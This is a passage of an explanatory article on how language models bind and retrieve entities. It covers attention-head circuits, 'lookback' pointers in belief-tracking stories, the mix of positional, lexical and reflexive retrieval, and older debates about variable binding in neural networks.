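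To check whether the 72 heads are enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced each remaining attention head's output with its average. Accuracy stayed at 66%, while random sets of 72 heads scored zero. Removing the position transmitters reduced accuracy to 23% in the full model and 2% in the isolated circuit, so heads outside the circuit can do some of the same work. Some of them may be backups that become active only when the main ones are missing.

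### Fine-tuned models reuse the circuit

Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in three models that developers had made by training LLaMA-7B further.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | The 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
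| Float-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

They conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism. When they searched Goat-7B and Float-7B for circuits from scratch, they found larger ones of 175 heads each, with the same four groups in the same roles. They describe these as roughly supersets of the original circuit, which is a little generous, since each contains only 54 of the original 72 heads and lacks 13 of the 40 value fetchers. The route that information takes and the roles of the groups were preserved better than the exact set of heads.

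Goat-7B's circuit also works in LLaMA-7B, where it scores 77%, higher than the full model. Some heads outside the circuit probably make the right answer less likely.

To locate the improvement, the researchers copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' output raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. This doesn't show that the value fetchers improved, because their output already contains the answer and would reflect any improvement earlier in the circuit. Copying the position transmitters' output, which carries a position rather than the object, also raised accuracy substantially. So at least part of the gain comes from better position information.

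### What a lookback is

In the 2025 paper, Prakash and colleagues give this kind of retrieval a general form, which they call a lookback. It has four parts:

- The **source reference** is information that identifies something in the text, such as an ordering ID for "first character".
- The **address** is a copy of the source reference at a later token.
- The **payload** is information stored at the same token as the address, which the model may need later.
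- The **pointer** is another copy of the source reference, at the token that needs the payload.

An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. When the two match, the head attends to the token with the address and retrieves the payload. The pointer and address don't have to be identical copies, as long as their query and key match. In the box circuit, the apple's position works like a pointer and the word "apple" is the payload.

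Storing information this way saves work because the question comes after the story. The model only has to label the facts so that it can retrieve them for any later question, rather than work out every possible answer in advance.

The vector at a name can't contain an attribute that comes later, but *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can still contain an address that a later token associates with that attribute. So the name may help with retrieval even if a probe doesn't find the attribute there.

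A lookback resembles an induction head, a type of attention head that continues repeated text. If a text contains "Bob Smith" and later "Bob" again, an induction head at the second "Bob" attends to "Smith" and predicts it as the next word. This works because the vector at "Smith" records that the previous token was "Bob". The second "Bob" matches that record directly, so it doesn't need a copy of it. In a lookback, the model copies the reference to both the pointer and the address, so they can be at unrelated tokens, such as a colon and the word "coffee".

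### From question to answer in one story

To test the idea, Prakash and colleagues built CausalToM, a set of templated stories in which two characters each fill a container. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The instructions say that characters know only what they did or saw themselves, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". Suppose the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model has to produce the answer at the colon. According to the hypothesis, it does so in five steps:

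1. It gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their type, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. At "coffee", it stores copies of the IDs of Carla and the cup. These are the address. The payload is the coffee's own ID, "second drink". It does the same at "beer" with the IDs from the first sentence.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the colon, where they form the pointer.
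4. In the **binding lookback**, the pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the ID "second drink".
5. In the **answer lookback**, that ID becomes the new pointer. It matches the ID at "coffee", and this time attention brings back the word itself.

It isn't obvious why the model would look up "coffee" twice, first for its ID and then for the word. The algorithm also doesn't specify how the model produces "unknown" when no address matches. For example, if the question is about Carla and the bottle, the pointer combines "second character" with "first container" and matches neither address, so "unknown" is the right answer.

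Patching one layer at a time in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, gave this timetable:

| Layers | Tokens | What the vectors carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | "beer" and "coffee" | The address and the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | The final colon | The ID of the right drink |
| 52–56 | The final colon | Attention fetches the word |
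| After 56 | The final colon | The word "coffee" |

For the addresses, Prakash and colleagues used a second story with the same words but the two sentences in reverse order. They copied the vector at "beer" in one story onto "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". Each copied vector stood for the same drink as the one it replaced but carried the ID from the other place in the order. The model switched to the wrong drink, most reliably when the vectors were copied at layers 33 to 38. Copying the word itself can't explain the switch, because each vector was copied onto the same word.

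To test the source references, the researchers replaced the vectors at the names and containers with vectors from a story that mentions them in the opposite order. This alone rarely changed the answer, but when they also froze the vectors at the drinks, the model switched to the other drink at layers 20 to 34. The hypothesis predicts both results, because the pointer and the address normally change together and still match, but freezing makes the address keep the old IDs while the pointer gets the new ones. This is good evidence that the model copies one source to both the pointer and the address.

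### An answer that neither run would give

The strongest evidence for the pointer is the experiment mentioned earlier in which the patched model answers "beer". Without patching, the two runs give "coffee" and "tea". Both questions ask what Carla believes the cup contains. The second story uses new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea.

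Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the colon from the second story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, so by then the vector contains the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

The copied vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which the later layers then looked up in the original story. It can't have contained the word "beer", because the second story doesn't mention beer.

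The remaining alternative is a pointer to token position. It would also produce "beer", because both stories follow the same template and the first drink is at about the same position in each.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) provides evidence against this alternative. The experiments used lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Zhou replaced the vector at the last token of a question with one from a different list. That list had other names and foods, and its question was about a different position. If that question was about the third fact, the model should now give the third food in the original list. The model gave the predicted food in 81% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Gemma-3-4B and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. When both questions were about the same position, the corresponding figures were between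 2% and 14%.

Zhou's hypothesis is that the vector at the end of a question is approximately a sum:

$$h(C,q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

The term $c_C$ depends on the text $C$, and $a_p$ depends only on the place $p$ of the fact that question $q$ asks about. If this is right, adding $a_2 - a_1$ to a question about the first fact should make the model answer with the second. Zhou estimated such differences from other lists. Across all pairs of places, adding them produced the predicted answer in 84%, 54% and 36% of cases in the same three models. Adding random directions almost never did. When Zhou used filler to separate order from token distance, Qwen2.5-7B followed order far more often than distance, and the other two models did so by smaller margins.

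Each place corresponds to a fact, not a name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about someone like Carol, the vector was closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the one for the third in at least 96% of cases.

As in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the pointer exists only partway through the network. At later layers, copying the vector also starts to transfer the other list's answer. Gemma-3-4B once produced "baked apple crumble", combining the first word of the other list's dish with a dish from its own list.

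Models seem to learn this early in training. Zhou compared saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and found that, after 5 billion training tokens, the vector depended on which person the question named. By 42 billion, it depended on order of mention, although the model still answered only about half the questions correctly.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found the same pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also takes images. They showed it a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. Then they replaced the vector at the final colon with the one from a run with a different image and question. When they did this at layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter from its own image that was in the same panel position as the other image's answer. From layer 30 on, it gave the other image's letter at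 least 95% of the time.

The route also resembles the box circuit. A group of 16 heads at the shape word identifies the relevant panel, and another 16 carry that information to the colon. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the second group from attending to the earlier text, the model kept its answer in only 8% of cases, compared with almost 100% when they did the same to random heads.

### When one character can see another

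In the story about the drinks, Bob doesn't know what Carla put in the cup, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Another version adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions.", which changes the right answer to "coffee". Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92% on stories with such sentences and 95% on stories without them.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles the added sentences with a third lookback, the **visibility lookback**. At the sentence about Bob observing Carla, the model forms a visibility ID, which marks who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer. When the model processes the question, attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves information about Carla, which lets the model treat her actions as known to Bob.

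To test this, they took a story in which Bob can't see Carla and copied in vectors from a story in which he can. They then checked where the copying changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Vectors replaced | Layers at which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentences | 10–23 |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement works alone. Prakash and colleagues argue that the lookup fails because replacing only one side pairs a new address with an old pointer, or the reverse. This result is weaker evidence for a pointer than the "beer" answer. If attention heads simply copied the information across over several layers, there could also be layers where only part of it had moved and neither place held enough.

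It is also uncertain what information the lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues speculate that it is the observed character's ordering ID, which the model then uses to find the right drink. When they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the model no longer reached the right answer, so the sentence does gather something from them. But with only two characters, "Carla's ID" and "the other character's ID" pick out the same person.

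Stories with three characters could help settle this, but none of the three models they studied could reliably answer the visibility questions in such stories. Newer models also have trouble with nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's accuracy, when it answers directly, falls from 92.0% on questions about one character's belief to 32.5% on fourth-order questions, which ask what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks.

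Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, changed the text instead of the vectors. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. When they switched which painter Carol sees, the model's answer about what colour she believes the cup is also switched in about 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B. When the text stated the belief outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), adding a sentence about who saw whom almost never changed the answer. So models seem to work out a belief from visibility only when the text doesn't state it. Steele and colleagues didn't locate the heads that work out the belief, so their result shows that the answer depends on the visibility sentence but doesn't show that the model uses a lookback.

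### Other models and less uniform stories

Prakash and colleagues repeated their experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 samples per test, and report the same mechanism in both. They patched only whole vectors in these models, whereas in Llama-3-70B-Instruct they had also patched just a small subspace of each vector, with similar effects. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they also found the binding and answer lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, as long as no character could see another.

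The three models were chosen because each scored above 80% on stories with and without visibility sentences. Most of the other models tested did not. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72% without visibility sentences and 31% with them. The experiments leave out wrong answers, so they don't show whether weaker models use a faulty version of the same mechanism or something else.

BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs, is a harder test because its stories differ much more from one another. In one experiment with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the right answer in the original story was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities. In a second, unrelated story, the right answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two. Copying the last token's vector from the second story into the original between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the first possibility in the original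 story. Copying it after layer 59 gave "thrilling plot". Two unrelated stories are unlikely to have their answers at matching token positions, so this result is also evidence against the vector being a pointer to a fixed token position.

The visibility lookback showed a similar pattern in BigToM. Replacing the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, and replacing the question worked after layer 26. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary, because changing one detail in these stories often makes the rest incoherent and they couldn't repeat every test. They also found that the pointer occupies quite different subspaces in BigToM and CausalToM, although it seems to carry the same information in both, so a tool that reads the pointer in one kind of story might fail on another.

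## Retrieval by position, by name and by direct pointer

In the story about Carla's cup, the vector at the final colon carried something like "the second drink", and attention then fetched whichever drink came second. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use two other mechanisms to retrieve bound items. They used longer lists to test what was by 2025 the prevailing view, that models generally retrieve these items by the order in which the text mentions them.

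The prevailing view rested on very small texts. Feng and Steinhardt, and Prakash and colleagues in their lookback paper, used texts with two or three groups of items, where a group might be a person, a container and a drink. A text with two groups has only a first and a last one, so it can't show what a model does in the middle of a list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the questions also always asked for the last item in a group. Experiments with seven boxes had also found retrieval by order, but copying a position led to the predicted object much less often.

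### Three ways to find the same item

Suppose a text reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and then asks "What does Tim love?" The final token could find the answer by carrying any of three kinds of information:

- In the **positional mechanism**, it carries the place of Tim's clause, "fourth", and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth clause.
- In the **lexical mechanism**, it carries the name "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to that name.
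- In the **reflexive mechanism**, it carries a pointer that originally came from the word "tea", and attention follows the pointer back to that word.

The lexical mechanism is probably the one most people would guess. It works here because the name comes before "tea", so the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim that the query can match.

But when the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer is at "Tim". That name comes before "tea", so its vector can't contain anything about tea, and a query for tea has nothing to match there. The positional mechanism doesn't have this problem, since the vector at "Tim" can record that the name belongs to the fourth clause whatever comes next.

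A direct pointer avoids this problem. When the model processes "tea" in the story, attention copies a pointer to "Tim" into that token's vector. When the model reaches "tea" in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer from it. The pointer then moves to the final token, where attention uses it to find "Tim" and retrieve the name. The reversal curse is a separate problem, because it concerns facts stored in the weights rather than the direction of attention within one text.

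### One patch, four possible answers

In ordinary text, the three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of texts in which a patch makes the mechanisms lead to different answers. The original is the text above, with the question about Tim. The altered text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Ann love?"

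They patched the final token's vector from the altered text into the original run. The model's answer then depends on what that vector carries:

| Information that decides the answer | What it leads to in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: "second clause" | Joe's clause | jam |
| Name: "Ann" | Ann's clause | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" in Pete's clause | pie |
| None of these (the patch has no effect) | Tim's clause | tea |

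The design's weakness is that "pie" is also the right answer to the question in the altered text, so the model might say "pie" because the vector already contains the answer rather than a pointer to it.

To separate these two explanations, the researchers replaced "pie" in the altered text with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. If the vector contains the answer itself, the model should now output "cod". If it contains a pointer to "cod", the pointer would have nothing to match in the original text. They ran this test in Gemma-2-2B on questions whose answer comes first in its clause, where the pointer should matter most, and the model did not output the new word.

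The model might still have been suppressing any answer missing from the text. To test this, the researchers repeated the patch one layer later, after retrieval, and the model did give the missing word. Blocking attention led to the same conclusion. When the final token couldn't attend to the pointed-to word in the text, the earlier patch stopped producing that word, but the later patch was unaffected.

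Further blocking experiments tested where the model gets each kind of information. On questions that need a pointer, accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the key word in the question (such as "tea") from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. On questions that the lexical mechanism can handle, accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the key word from attending to any of the items in the story. These results fit the idea that the name in the question is enough for a lexical search, while the model has to get a pointer from the story.

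### What happens in a list of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran their main experiments on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, all from 2024, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten templated tasks with up to 20 groups of items. In the music task, for example, John performs rock music on the piano and Mary performs pop music on the guitar. They tested all nine models on the music task and a task about boxes, but only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten tasks.

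In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, position almost entirely determined the answer when the pasted vector came from a question about the first or last group. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20% of the model's answers. There, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its clause and the lexical mechanism when it came last, as one would expect from the direction of attention. When the answer was between two other items, the model used both.

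The same pattern appeared in the other models and tasks, and when the researchers varied the wording from clause to clause. Within the Qwen2.5 family, position became more effective as models got larger.

For groups in the middle of the list, many answers matched none of the three predictions. They were mostly items from clauses close to the one that position indicated, so a vector that carried "tenth" might lead to the ninth or eleventh item. By contrast, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favoured a single item. Linear probes suggest why position is so imprecise. They easily distinguished the first and last groups by their vectors, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model can't separate two markers that are too close together.

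A list with more groups is also longer, so either the number of groups or the length of the text could cause the change. To separate the two, the researchers padded shorter lists with sentences that contained nothing to bind, until each was as long as a list of 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups and changed only slightly with the padding.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, repeated the positional test in Gemma-2-2B with ten groups. They swapped the final vectors between pairs of prompts and checked whether the results matched what position predicts in both directions. Only 24% of pairs passed. They then searched for a large set of prompts in which nearly every pair passed, without using information about where in the list each question pointed. The resulting set contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last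 one. Geiger worked on both papers and the model is the same, so this is a useful check on the analysis but provides little evidence about other models.

#### What the 20% figure measures

The 20% figure applies when the patch makes the three signals conflict. In ordinary text they agree, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two signals, the model consistently gave the answer those two signals shared. An imprecise signal around the right clause can still help a more precise one. The lexical signal had more effect when it pointed to a clause near the one that position indicated, and less when it pointed to a clause near the one that the reflexive pointer indicated. Position may therefore contribute more to ordinary answers about the middle of a list than 20% suggests.

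In earlier experiments, Zhou copied vectors between lists with different names and foods, and the models often followed order. But any name or food the copied vector referred to was missing from the receiving list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models fall back on position in this situation, with noisy results. So Zhou's experiments show that models can retrieve by order, but not how much they rely on it when the lists share names.

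### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a small causal model that predicts how a patched language model will answer. It gives the candidate answer in each clause $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the example about Ann, they are 2, 1 and 3. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one clause only. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, which also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses. Its width depends on the place in a list of $n$ clauses:

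$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

The lexical and reflexive weights can differ from clause to clause, so with 20 clauses the formula has 44 numbers to learn. To fit them, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices and, for each combination, averaged the probability the language model assigned to each of the 20 candidates. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing.

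They compared predicted and actual probabilities using Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its clause | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, position limited to one clause | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
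| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, limited to one clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the lexical term has little effect when the answer comes first, and removing the reflexive term has little effect when the answer comes last. This matches the patching results. The learned bell curve was also narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

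The paper reports 95% agreement between its formula and the model's output, compared with 44% for the prevailing view. The 95% is the average similarity between the predicted and actual distributions, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts correctly. The 44% also understates how well position alone can predict the output, because it comes from a version that puts all its probability on one clause and does worse than treating every clause as equally likely. Modelling position as a bell curve, without the other two mechanisms, scores about 0.76 on average. In Qwen2.5-7B it scores between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task, against 0.92 to 0.94 for the full formula. The other two mechanisms therefore clearly improve the predictions, but by less than the difference between 44% and 95% suggests.

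Averaging also hides whether the model mixes the name and the pointer in every prompt or follows the name in half the prompts and the pointer in the other half. The formula describes only the balance across many prompts, which would look much the same in both cases.

### Losing track in the middle

A model can rely less on position in the middle of a list without making more mistakes there. In the slides for their conference presentation, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stayed above 98% as they added groups. The other two mechanisms made up for the vague positional signal.

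They then lengthened the text by inserting filler, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. In Gemma-2-2B on the boxes task, the mixture changed little at first, even when the text had ten times as many tokens. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional signal became vaguer. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information was left for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, while the second half kept more.

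Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models get "lost in the middle" of long contexts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) traces the phrase to Liu and colleagues, who found that models answered well when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the context and poorly when it was in the middle. It adds that in large models on natural text, the end is usually stronger than the beginning. That fits the padding experiment, in which positional information lasted better in the second half.

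The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the experiment measured how patches change answers and not why unpatched answers go wrong. If the explanation is right, when unpatched models make mistakes about the middle of a long text, they should often answer with an item from a neighbouring clause. Counting such mistakes would be a simple test. The filler was also easy to ignore because it contained nothing to bind, while a real document of that length would mention many other people and things.

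Newer models still have trouble with the middle of a context, though possibly for different reasons. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed maths problems in 8,000 tokens of filler and tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of problems that appeared once in the middle and 92% of those that appeared there twice. MiMo-v2-Flash rose from 22% to 70%, while a Qwen model stayed at 4%. Putting the second copy at the end instead brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy for problems at the end. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end no longer fully worked for two of the four models tested. A model can fail this test by overlooking the problem or working on something else, so the results don't show that models made binding errors.

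Training can remove much of the effect. *LongCrafter* (2026) moved the document with the answer to five different places among 20 documents. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B found it almost every time after training on the paper's data. After training on other datasets, their accuracy fell as the document came later, to about 71% for one combination of model and dataset and 40% for another. These models didn't show the usual pattern, in which a document is easier to find at the end than in the middle.

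Long lists can also cause errors at any position. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* gave models lists of arbitrary pairs and measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from the one-pair score to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.82. In a wider sweep, the Pythia models crossed the halfway point at 3 to 6 pairs, whether they had 410 million parameters or 12 billion. Qwen2.5-3B reached the test's limit of 24 pairs. So the accuracy above 98% doesn't carry over to every model of similar size, and training seems to matter as well as size. The experiment didn't examine which mechanism fails.

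### Architecture and training change the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the mixture as a universal strategy, but all nine of their models use the same kind of position-dependent rotation as LLaMA in every attention layer. Many newer models vary this. In some, for example, certain layers attend only to nearby tokens, while the layers that attend to the whole text use a different rotation or none.

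In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same patching test on 22 models, using lists of 20 groups. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that use the rotation uniformly. In the nine hybrid models, which include Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common. Position determined 46% of patched answers in Qwen2.5-72B and 17% in Gemma-4-2B. But the difference is small near the boundary between uniform and hybrid models. Llama-3.1-8B, which is uniform, answered by position in 24.1% of cases and by name in 23.1%. For the hybrid Command R7B, the figures were 21.8% and 23.8%.

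Those models differ in many ways besides how they represent position, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that another group had trained with the same settings. Removing the rotation from the layers that see the whole text cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. Limiting half of the layers to nearby tokens without removing any rotation didn't lower the ratio. A probe read an item's place in the list less accurately in the model without the global rotation (83% compared with 95%), but it read the bound object equally well in both.

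This is good evidence that a model's design affects how it retrieves. But even the small uniform model followed the name in 57% of cases and position in only 18%, so it does not closely match the larger uniform models. The small models also did only the boxes task, which favours the lexical mechanism.

Training data also affects how a model retrieves information. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text about up to eight coloured shapes. It was perfect on lists of that length but got only 37% right on longer ones, and patching showed that it relied almost entirely on position. They then continued its training with pictures of the shapes, where a shape's position gives no information about the answer. The model switched to matching by content and kept doing so when it returned to text. Its accuracy on longer lists rose to 70%, although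 it had never trained on more than eight shapes.

Buzeta and colleagues think this may explain why Qwen models with vision often do better on text-only retrieval than the language models they come from. On one such task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76% and Qwen3-8B scored 63%. The vision versions also relied somewhat more on content, but in Qwen2.5 the difference was very small. The two follow-ups also disagree about the original Qwen2.5 language models. Buzeta and colleagues found more retrieval by content than by position, while Enouen and Galhotra found more use of position than of the lexical mechanism in all four sizes they tested. Both used the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, so the exact proportions probably depend a good deal on the tasks and patching details.

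The prompt may also change the mixture. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when a text describes removing an object from one box, Gemma models also lower the scores of objects in other boxes, in a pattern resembling the spread of the positional signal. This effect largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

Each kind of retrieval seems to have its own weaknesses. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers, each with a four-word label, in 16,000 tokens of essays and asked models for one of them. When the labels had two words in common, the small uniform model found the right number 85% of the time, compared with 57% for the model without the global rotation. When the task was to return several numbers for the same label, the uniform model scored 35% and the other model 81%. These results fit the expectation that a search by content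 is good at finding everything relevant but bad at telling similar labels apart.

The mechanism can't be the whole explanation, though. The model that limits half of its layers to nearby tokens and keeps the rotation everywhere hadn't shifted towards content, but it scored 75% on similar labels, also below the uniform model. In a longer version of the test, about half of that model's wrong answers contained none of the four numbers, whereas the model without the global rotation mostly gave another label's number when it was wrong.

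## Whether transformers learn variables in the classical sense

A conventional computer program keeps the value of x at an address in memory, so it doesn't need a mixture of position, name and pointer to look it up. An instruction such as "double x" works on whatever value is stored there. In the classical sense, a variable is a place that can hold any value, with rules that apply whatever it holds. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) quotes a definition from the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues, in which binding ties a variable to "an arbitrary instantiation of that variable". "Arbitrary" includes instances never encountered before. English speakers, for example, can form the past tense of a verb they have never heard, so their rule can't be a list of known verbs.

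*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) draws three conditions from Marcus's account: we can define an operation on a variable without mentioning the variable's current value, the operation does the same thing to every value, and we can still recover from its output which value went with which variable.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind works on structured symbols and that, at the level of thoughts, it can't be a neural network. They called systems that operate on structured symbols "classical" and networks of simple weighted units "connectionist". The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

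1. Thinking involves representations. Both sides accept this.
2. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John.
3. The best explanation is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. Connectionist representations have no such parts. A unit that stands for "A and B" can activate a unit that stands for "A", but it doesn't contain that unit in the way the expression "A&B" contains "A".
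5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a classical system, much as circuits implement a computer. In that case, they argued, the classical theory would explain thought, and the network would only be the hardware.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, challenged premise 4 by building network representations that do have parts. He represents each role (such as "lover") and each filler (such as John) as a vector, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, and adds up the results:

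$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1). The two sentences then give different grids of numbers:

$$\text{John loves the girl: } \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{The girl loves John: } \begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

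To find the lover in the first sentence, we multiply the sentence's grid by the lover role (1, 1) and divide by 2, the squared length of that role vector. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John.

If we add all four vectors instead, both sentences give (6, 3), so the total doesn't show who loves whom. The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found are also additive, but they avoid this problem because a transformer keeps a separate vector at each token. John plus the lover role is (2, 3) at one token, and the girl plus the loved role is (4, 0) at another. Swapping the roles gives (2, 1) and (4, 2). Keeping the vectors separate therefore helps preserve which role belongs to whom, as multiplication does in Smolensky's scheme.

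Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning no role is a weighted sum of the others. But the simple method of multiplying by the role itself works cleanly only if the roles are at right angles. If the loved role were (1, 0), retrieving the lover this way would return John plus half of the girl. This resembles the confusion between binding IDs that are too close together.

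The roles also have to distinguish individuals. If the only roles are "resident" and "country", the total is the same for Alice in France and Bob in Thailand as for Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Smolensky describes this problem using pairs of letters and shows that more specific roles, such as "comes just before b", solve it.

This shows that a network can have representations with recoverable parts, but not that it must. Another network could use an unrelated vector for every sentence, and so understand a sentence without understanding its mirror image. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether models of this kind met the challenge without merely implementing a classical system. Smolensky didn't want mere implementation, which he thought would be as brittle as symbolic AI. He expected symbols to describe a network's processing only approximately.

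### A transformer that learns to follow assignments

Smolensky specified his representations by hand. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested whether training alone could produce variable binding. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers on short programs like this one:

```
b = 8
a = 3
q = b
e = a
z = q
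#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. Finding it takes three steps, from z to q to b to 8, and the lines about a and e are distractors. The programs in the dataset had 16 assignments, with letters as variables and single digits as values, and the answer was one to four steps away. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs and kept 49,000 for testing. They made long distractor chains common because, in early experiments, the model could succeed by picking the value of the longest chain.

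The model had no other training data, and it learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no method for choosing it |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Favours the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then above 99.9% | Follows the chain from the variable in the question |

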